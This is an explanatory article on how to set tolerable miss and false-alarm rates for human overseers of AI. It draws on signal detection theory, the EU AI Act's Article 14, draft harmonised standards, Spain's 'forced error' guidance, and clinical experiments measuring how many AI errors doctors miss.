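# Setting tolerable miss rates for human oversight of AI

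## What a miss rate is and why it cannot be set alone

Human oversight of AI means having a person monitor an AI system and step in when its output or action is wrong or dangerous. This overseer might be a radiologist who reads a scan after an AI tool has marked it, or a bank employee who reviews automated credit decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

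Few such laws specify how many of the system's errors the overseer has to catch. The obvious way to do so is to limit the miss rate, which is the share of real errors that the overseer fails to catch. But that limit means little without a limit on false alarms, some knowledge of how common errors are, and a decision about what counts as catching an error.

### The four outcomes of a check

An AI output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or overrides it, so a check can end in four ways. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and one overseer checks them all.

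| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Caught error: 140 | Missed error: 60 |
| Output is correct | Wrong override: 490 | Correct acceptance: 9,310 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of errors that the overseer catches, here 140 of 200, or 70%. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. To calculate any of these, someone needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer to score each decision against.

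The 5% false alarm rate does more damage here than the 30% miss rate, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The overseer removes 140 of the AI's 200 errors but adds 490, leaving 550. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

With base rate p, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the share of outputs that end up wrong is pm + (1 − p)f. The overseer reduces errors only if p(1 − m) is greater than (1 − p)f. At a 2% base rate and a 30% miss rate, f must stay below about 1.4%. Improving the AI makes it harder for the overseer to reduce errors further. If a better model made only 50 errors in 10,000, the same overseer would have to keep f below about 0.35%.

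Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they often are not. If a missed error does more than three and a half times the harm of a wrong override (490 divided by 140), the overseer in the example is still worth having. A missed brain haemorrhage probably exceeds a needless second look at a scan by more than that. The arithmetic also assumes that every wrong override replaces a right result with a wrong one. Where a flag only sends the case to a colleague, the harm is delay and extra work. The miss rate leaves out the harm from wrong overrides entirely, so an overseer who rejected all 10,000 outputs would have a miss rate of zero.

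### Skill and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory deals with this trade-off wherever an observer has to tell two kinds of thing apart under uncertainty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that detection depends on two separate things: how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, and how inclined they are to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, although someone must first choose a standard of fairness to identify the unfair ones.

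The theory pictures the overseer as forming an impression of how suspicious each output looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer adopts a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags whatever lies above it. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). A d′ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell errors from correct outputs at all. The position of the cut-off, c, is zero when the overseer leans neither way, negative when the overseer flags readily and positive when the overseer is reluctant. Both come from two observable rates, the sensitivity H and the false alarm rate F:

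d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing, since the share of errors caught depends on d′ and c together.)

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an observer with a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5, who detects 93.3% of signals and raises a false alarm on 30.9% of everything else. Shift the criterion to +0.5, leave d′ alone, and the figures become 69.1% and 6.7%. Applied to the 10,000 outputs, this gives two overseers of equal skill:

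| Overseer | d′ | c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Missed errors | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to flag | 2 | −0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 13 | 3,023 |
| Slow to flag | 2 | +0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 62 | 655 |

A rule that capped the miss rate at 10% would pass the quick overseer and fail the slow one, though both are equally good at recognising errors. An overseer could also meet the cap without getting any better, simply by flagging more. The overseer in the original example, with 30% misses and 5% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.2. If this person flagged enough to cut misses to 10%, the false alarm rate would rise to about 19%, and wrong overrides would rise from 490 to roughly 1,840. Cutting misses to 10% while holding false alarms at 5% takes a d′ of about 2.9, which requires better information, training or tools.

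At the opposite extreme, an overseer with a d′ of 2 facing a 2% base rate would leave the fewest total errors by overriding outputs very reluctantly. The overseer would catch 34 of the 200 errors and wrongly override 16 correct outputs, leaving 182 errors in total (166 missed and 16 introduced). The resulting miss rate of 83% would be unacceptable for cancer diagnoses. The best miss rate therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

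These figures assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful. Yes-or-no decisions alone cannot test it, so the overseer would have to rate how suspicious each output looks. Even so, the distinction between skill and criterion matters in practice. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, which calls for different remedies than a loss of skill. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that a fall in detection can come from either a lower d′ or a stricter criterion. False alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second, but if they start near zero, they have no room to fall and can no longer be used to distinguish the two causes.

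People who receive advice from AI appear to have little skill at telling when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework of Langer, Baum and Schlicker to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people first disagreed with the AI, they kept their own judgement in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was right. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. Both rates cover only disagreements, about a third of all cases. The 80% is therefore not a sensitivity, because it leaves out the AI errors that people had also made themselves. Many participants were laypeople recruited online, and trained overseers may do better.

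### Noticing an error and acting on it in time

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong and then act before the harm occurs, and either step can fail. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring and intervention as separate processes with separate preconditions, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a caught error is also corrected.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in its four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and fitting intentions. An overseer may fail to stop the system because the stop button does not work, even if they know exactly what is going wrong, or because they cannot tell when to press it.

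The probability of noticing an error and the probability of correcting it multiply. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the main US food assistance programme, treats the two separately, although there the AI flags errors and a human reviewer corrects them. Both probabilities start at 80%, so reviewing the AI's flags fixes 64% of detectable errors. This review brings 17 jurisdictions to the study's target if either probability is lowered to 60%, and 21 if either is raised to 100%. A weak second step therefore reduces corrections as much as a weak first one. If the overseer of the 10,000 outputs noticed 140 errors but fixed only 80% of them in time, 112 would be corrected, and the miss rate that matters to the people affected would be 44% instead of 30%.

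Time is often the binding constraint on human review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build and test software, includes as one condition for such review that the time available for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. An action that does not meet this condition does not belong in a queue for human approval. Any figure for misses should therefore come with a statement of whether an error counts as caught when it is flagged or only once the correction has taken effect.

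### Automation bias and the risk that remains

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, reproduces the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, as when a doctor orders treatment because the software marked healthy tissue as a tumour.

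In signal detection terms, automation bias can do harm in two ways. Trust in the machine can make the overseer more reluctant to flag outputs, which shifts the criterion. It can also lead the overseer to stop looking for independent evidence, which lowers d′. (In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake-ID checks, the frequency of mismatches also affected the criterion, but not d′.) The AI Act names automation bias and obliges providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to enable awareness of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain this duty and expect it to be hard to enforce. Awareness might well make an overseer more willing to flag outputs, but it does not supply better evidence about which ones are wrong.

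Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, including human oversight. Tolerable risk is the level that society or a regulator accepts in a given setting in return for a benefit. The same miss rate can leave very different residual risks, depending on how many errors the system makes and how much harm each one does. A 30% miss rate leaves 60 errors uncaught if the system makes 200 and 600 if it makes 2,000, and 60 missed haemorrhages do far more harm than 60 misfiled invoices. Wrong overrides also add to residual risk, since a patient whose correct diagnosis is overturned by a doctor is no better off because the error was human. A tolerable miss rate therefore has to be based on a judgement about tolerable risk, the base rate and the harm that each kind of mistake does.

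### Presence, ability or measured detection

Should a rule require a person to be present, to be able to intervene, or to catch a measured share of errors?

The presence of a human overseer is the easiest thing to verify, but it guarantees the least. *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the risks. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did not make it more accurate. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and contrasts this with a merely symbolic gesture.

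Requiring the overseer to be able to do the job goes further. An auditor can confirm that the overseer has had training, has the authority to override the system and has a stop button that works. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that an organisation could tick every box on such a checklist without its overseers detecting much, though they see the appeal of checklists, which are cheap and resemble existing audits. The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues are more demanding than a typical checklist, but they still describe what makes good oversight possible without specifying how often it succeeds.

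Measuring detection directly would close that gap. Testers could have overseers monitor a system for a set period, perhaps with known mistakes inserted (seeded errors), and record which errors they catch and which correct outputs they override. Langer, Lazar and Baum regard such empirical testing as the better evidence but note its drawbacks. It requires specialist staff, its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to repeat it after each system update or change of personnel. For some harms, especially unfairness, there may be no agreed ground truth to score against. The rule would also need at least two numbers, one for misses and one for correct outputs overridden, because an overseer can meet any limit on misses by flagging everything.

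## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss or how often they may wrongly override a system. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively", and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards that are mostly still drafts. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring or asylum. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

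### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text consolidated to 27 July 2026, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as the systems are in use. It mentions suitable interface tools as one means of doing so. This goes further than requiring someone to be present, because a person cannot oversee a system that gives no sign of what it is doing. But the paragraph concerns what the system makes possible, and an overseer may still miss half the errors of a system that people could oversee effectively.

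Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers therefore often deal with errors that better data, design and testing have failed to remove.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a system that recommends insulin doses might block every dose until a doctor confirms it and might also tell hospitals how many patients one doctor can safely supervise. "Commensurate" implies stricter oversight where more is at stake,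 but the paragraph does not specify how much stricter.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
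- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The first three abilities help the overseer notice an error, and the last two let them act on it. Detection appears only in the first, as an aim of monitoring. A provider could enable all five without knowing how many errors overseers catch.

The only quantity in the article is in paragraph 5, which requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system. This sets the number of overseers but not the rate at which they must detect errors.

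### Accuracy, residual risk and the deployer's duties

The Act treats the AI system's own errors differently. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the technical documentation must also include the "overall expected level of accuracy" and the accuracy for specific groups of people. The Act does not set these figures, but a deployer receives a number to compare with its own experience.

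A declared accuracy of 98% corresponds to a base rate of 2%, or 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, if the system performs as well in use as it did in testing. How many outputs are still wrong after a person has checked them also depends on that person's misses and false alarms. The overseer in the earlier example, with 30% misses and 5% false alarms, left 550 wrong, which is worse than the AI alone. An overseer with 10% misses and 1% false alarms would leave 118, which is better than the AI alone. The provider would declare the same accuracy in both cases.

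Article 9(5) requires the provider's risk management to bring residual risk down to a level judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. A provider that relies on human oversight to reach that level is assuming some miss rate, even if it never states one. Suppose the provider considers 50 uncorrected errors in 10,000 outputs acceptable and the system makes 200. Ignoring any errors overseers introduce by overriding correct outputs, they have to correct at least 150 of the 200, a miss rate of no more than 25%. If they correct in time only 80% of the errors they notice, they have to notice about 94% of all errors. Article 9(5) does not expressly require the provider to calculate these rates, but the judgement that the risk is acceptable depends on them.

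The people who determine the real miss rate usually work for the deployer. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". VDE, a German electrical engineering association, says the same article also requires deployers to operate the system according to its instructions, implement the oversight measures, ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The last duty depends on someone noticing the problem. These duties make the deployer responsible for the overseer's working conditions, but they don't set a level of performance that the overseer must reach.

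This division makes Article 9(5) harder to apply in practice. The provider has to judge residual risk before the system goes on sale, when it may not know who will oversee the system, how tired they will be or how many cases they will check an hour. It could test representative overseers and state the conditions under which the results hold. Without such a test, it has to guess how well overseers will perform when it estimates residual risk.

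These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 14 is unmarked, so its wording is the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

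### How harmonised standards fill the gaps

EU product law often states a general requirement and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard and, if satisfied with the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must demonstrate compliance without that presumption. A standard could therefore define "effectively overseen" concretely, such as by a test procedure or a maximum miss rate, without any change to the Act.

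A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies, is responsible for the AI standards. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already listed human oversight and accuracy among the requirements that the future Act would contain. Progress was slow, so in October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also says that each draft will still go through a public enquiry, but if the outcome is positive, the organisations can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A request made during the enquiry to add a detection rate might therefore not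 affect the first edition.

So far the committee has completed a standard on quality management, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports its approval in June and describes it as turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify, including measures on human oversight. In October the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on a Spanish engineering portal. The more specific standards that bear on detection are at an earlier stage ("pr" before a number marks a draft):

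| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June 2026; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; listed publication date of 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft for enquiry dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Published as a draft in Germany on 7 August 2026; enquiry there ran to 7 October 2026 |

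Human oversight now has its own part of the 18229 series, Part 3. Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, and some documents still describe it that way, but its current draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

Outsiders have limited ways to follow this work, though it may settle what the law means in practice. The German standards institute DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

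### The draft standard on human oversight

According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, the draft standard prEN 18229-3 contains requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. Its main audience is organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard could hardly set one miss rate for all sectors, because base rates and harms differ so much between uses such as insulin pumps and exam marking. It could, however, specify how providers should measure a miss rate and justify the one they accept.

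The public contents list of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has three headings that bear directly on miss rates: "Reaction timeframe", "Limitations on residual risk" and "Testing for automation bias". "Reaction timeframe" is in a group on risk management, which also has headings for "Overload and conflict" and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The heading on residual risk is among the clauses on measures that the deployer carries out.

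The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. A miss means something different in each. A reviewer who finds a wrongly refused loan the next day may still be able to reverse the decision, whereas someone monitoring a moving vehicle may have only seconds to act. With alerts, a person may never look at an error that the alert system failed to flag, so the overall miss rate includes the alert system's own misses. Later headings in the draft ("Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition") correspond closely to the powers in Article 14(4).

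No heading mentions a detection rate, a miss rate or a false alarm rate, but the clauses themselves could still contain figures. A clause headed "Limitations on residual risk", for example, could set a numerical ceiling, require documentation or do something else. Judging by the page numbers, the clause on testing for automation bias is short, since it starts and ends on the same page. If it requires a test, the important details are how many errors the testers insert, whether they also count wrong overrides, and what result counts as a failure.

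### The draft standard on risk management

The companion draft, prEN 18228, is more explicit about numbers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also monitors the effectiveness of its controls throughout the system's life.

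A provider that applied this process thoroughly would probably arrive at a miss rate for its overseers. Oversight is a control that affects the probability of harm, and the draft has providers monitor how effective their controls are. But two providers of similar systems could set different criteria and so accept different miss rates. One might tolerate 10 uncorrected errors in 10,000 outputs and the other 100, and both could follow the standard if they justified their criteria properly.

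There is a sound reason to leave the level open, because the standard covers every kind of high-risk system and its contents list includes an annex on differences in how fundamental rights are protected. But this also lets the company that sells the product judge how much harm the public should bear. Two terms in the draft limit the provider's freedom somewhat. "Objective evidence" means data that support the truth of something, obtained through observation, measurement, testing or other means. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice.

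The draft's definitions of "performance" and "testing in real-world conditions" do not guarantee a measurement of human performance. The draft defines "performance" as the ability of the AI system to achieve its intended purpose, which leaves out the overseer. Its definition of testing in real-world conditions is broader and allows for usability studies as well as checks of the system's performance. A test of whether doctors notice wrong doses could fit that definition, but the definition alone does not require one.

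### Why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce

Article 14(4)(b) is the part of the Act that deals most directly with why overseers miss errors, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can enforce it. They first note that Article 14 addresses providers, in keeping with EU product-safety law, but automation bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. Psychologists have linked this bias to fatigue, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for results, the social environment and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the other factors, or at least has more influence over them.

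A hospital that halves the time doctors have to review AI-generated diagnoses could increase automation bias without any change to the software. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could partly close this gap by reading it together with Article 14. On that reading, which they consider plausible, the "necessary" training and support would include whatever the deployer can do to make overseers aware of the bias.

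The duty also covers only awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot satisfy it merely by warning in the manual that people tend to trust machines too much. They reason that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings work cannot know whether it has met that requirement. They also note that a deployer can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as by cutting the overseer's workload. Because the duty is framed around awareness, it is unclear whether it covers such measures.

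Proving a breach is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind and an authority would have to infer its absence from the overseer's decisions. One accepted error proves little, since an attentive person might have made the same mistake without the AI. Showing a bias normally takes many decisions and a comparison, and recreating the workplace as an experiment after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine the instructions overseers received, or look for time stamps that suggest they approved outputs faster than they could have read them.

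Even a good record of decisions is of limited use when nobody agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment system whose provider defines fairness as selecting candidates from a minority group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the system fails the provider's test. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on statistics. Inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%, so in a group this small the test can hardly show whether the overseer missed anything.

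This objection has less force for tasks with a clear ground truth. Doctors can usually establish later whether a scan showed a haemorrhage, and testers can insert errors whose correct answers they already know. Proof is also easier if the testing happens before deployment, because a planned test can collect the many decisions that an investigation after a single accident lacks. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose the cost on all high-risk systems.

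Because the Act names only automation bias, providers could also overcorrect. To show that they have dealt with over-reliance, they might design systems that encourage people to doubt correct outputs. Such a design would shift the overseer's criterion without raising d′. The extra mistakes would harm deployers and the people whose correct decisions an overseer reversed. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the law may deliberately allow this to keep decisions in human hands.

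As a remedy, they propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI more generally. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with new evidence. The definition of the state of the art in prEN 18228 is more cautious and does not necessarily include the latest research if that research is still experimental. A provider could therefore follow accepted practice in risk management and leave out recent findings on how often people miss AI errors.

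Some systems may avoid Article 14 on the assumption that human review works. Article 6(3) exempts certain Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. These include systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides before launch whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a system decisive even if it is only supposed to support human judgment, and that the exemption sets no standard for checking the quality of the human review.

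In a data protection case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on an automated score. If it did, the decision could count as automated even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still fall under the data protection rules on automated decisions. The Court's test is based on the machine's actual influence on the result, so it is closer to measuring oversight than a check of the overseer's formal powers, but it does not measure how many errors the person caught.

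### Spain's "forced error" test

National authorities have begun to offer practical advice while the standards are unfinished. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), developed a non-binding guide to Article 14 from a pilot scheme with companies and last revised it on 10 December 2025. As a modest minimum, the guide calls for "human presence at some point in the process" and for a system whose reasoning and results can be interpreted.

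The detailed recommendations in AESIA's guide go well beyond having a person present. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high. It is less keen on later review because harm to a person's rights may be difficult to reverse. In its insulin pump example, a doctor confirms or adjusts each proposed dose. In another, a public official checks the amount of aid that a system proposes for a family. AESIA acknowledges that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in every one, but it does not say how quickly someone can check them without missing more errors.

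AESIA's most relevant proposal is a "forced error" mode to address automation bias. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train overseers before the system goes live. For example, the insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To proceed, the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error.

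This is a seeded-error test, and it could produce the miss rate that Article 14 leaves out. But AESIA does not specify how many errors to insert or what share an overseer has to catch. Its instructions cover only responses to wrong outputs, so testers would also need to record how often overseers reject correct doses.

Results from a test environment may also overstate how many errors an overseer would catch at work. People who know they are being tested may pay closer attention, and frequent inserted errors may make them more likely to flag outputs than they would be at work, where errors are rare. A deployer could reduce the second problem by mixing the errors into a large number of correct outputs, but this would make the test much longer.

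AESIA also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. These logs would show how often overseers intervene in live use, without anyone having to insert errors. But if a system is wrong 2% of the time and the overseer overrides it 2% of the time, the overseer could have caught every error or rejected only correct outputs. To find out which, someone has to review a sample of past cases, including those the overseer accepted, and determine the correct output for each.

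## How many AI errors people miss in experiments

Researchers have already run tests much like the one AESIA recommends, mostly with doctors. The researchers show participants AI output that is sometimes wrong, often because they inserted errors deliberately, and record what the participants accept. In the larger experiments where a miss rate can be calculated, people missed between a third and four-fifths of the AI's errors. Many papers report only overall accuracy, which combines the cases the AI got wrong with those it got right, so calculating a miss rate takes extra work or is impossible.

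### Heart sounds from a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but set its recommendations to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

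Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and only two answers were possible, so every wrong answer from a participant matched the AI's. Participants therefore missed 41.7% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

In the first block, participants had the opposite problem and overrode correct recommendations. The AI was right 90% of the time, so they would have scored 90% by always agreeing with it. They scored 81.5%, which means they must have overridden at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations, and as many as 21% if they caught all of its errors. The published averages for the first three blocks do not allow a more exact estimate.

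Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. In the last block, this group missed 47.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.4% for those who saw the recommendation first, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected this method, called cognitive forcing, to help. The cognitive forcing group's accuracy before seeing the recommendation did not fall significantly over the experiment, so the sounds had not become much harder to classify. Their confidence did fall, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

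Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Many people therefore rejected individual wrong answers without concluding that the AI had broken down. Article 14 also covers noticing such a breakdown, but a miss rate for single outputs does not measure whether people notice it. Hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot a decline, because they can compare results across many patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which someone corrects one output at a time.

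The mismatched images may have confused participants as well as warning them, which could have affected the 41.7% estimate. Tiredness could also have affected it, because the blocks always came in the same order. The last block can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because it contained no correct recommendations to override.

### Knee scans and the 45.5% figure

An experiment with a more reliable AI gave a much better result. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

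In the paper, 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI (132 of 290) involved automation bias, meaning that a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This percentage is a share of the clinicians' mistakes rather than the AI's, so it is not a miss rate. If the clinicians had made only those 132 mistakes, the figure would have been 100%, even though they would have missed fewer of the AI's errors.

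The paper's breakdown of all 8,000 readings does allow a miss rate:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| AI right | 90.3% | 0.6% |

The AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings, and both it and the clinicians were wrong in 3.0%, so the clinicians missed about 33% of its errors. They overrode only 0.7% of its correct diagnoses. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9, which is high enough for clinicians to cut misses to 10% if they overrode 5% of correct diagnoses. Doing so would have raised the share of wrong diagnoses from 3.6% to about 5.5%. Requiring a 10% miss rate would therefore have made the results worse, unless missing an AI error does considerably more harm than overriding a correct diagnosis.

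The AI's bad advice accounts for only about ten percentage points of the 33%. Without the AI, the same clinicians got about 23% of those scans wrong, presumably because some were hard for people too. The 132 cases attributed to automation bias probably also include some ordinary inconsistency, since people who read a scan twice do not always reach the same answer. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI was wrong, so they can't have got the right answer from the AI.

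Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible definitions of successful oversight. In the first, the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. In the second, they do no worse than the person alone. The knee clinicians met both definitions. The heart-sound participants did not meet the first when the AI was good or the second when it was bad. Yet the two miss rates, 33% and 42%, are not far apart. The larger differences were in how often the AI was wrong and how often people overrode it when it was right.

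In the knee study, the AI misled clinicians less often if they had more experience in the specialty. On the same set of scans, it misled each sports medicine expert 1.6 times on average, each trainee 3.1 times and each clinician from outside the specialty 4.5 times. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that it had misled them at all, so overseers' own estimates of how often they follow bad advice can't replace measurements.

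Experience also mattered in an older experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, to build up trust, and then 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the wrong rating about 80% of the time, moderately experienced readers 75% and very experienced readers 55%. These figures may overstate how often readers accepted the wrong suggestion, because a reader could reject the suggested category and choose a different wrong one. The inexperienced readers also got about 20% of the cases wrong when the suggestion was right, so they were about as likely to abandon a correct suggestion as to fix a wrong one.

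### Drafts written by a language model

Checking a written draft differs from checking a diagnosis because a draft contains many statements and the error may be an omission. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a 2025 study, is useful because the AI's errors arose naturally. The researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one that described procedures nobody had performed, including a splint. Five of the six physicians who worked from the drafts removed the false passage, and the least experienced left it in.

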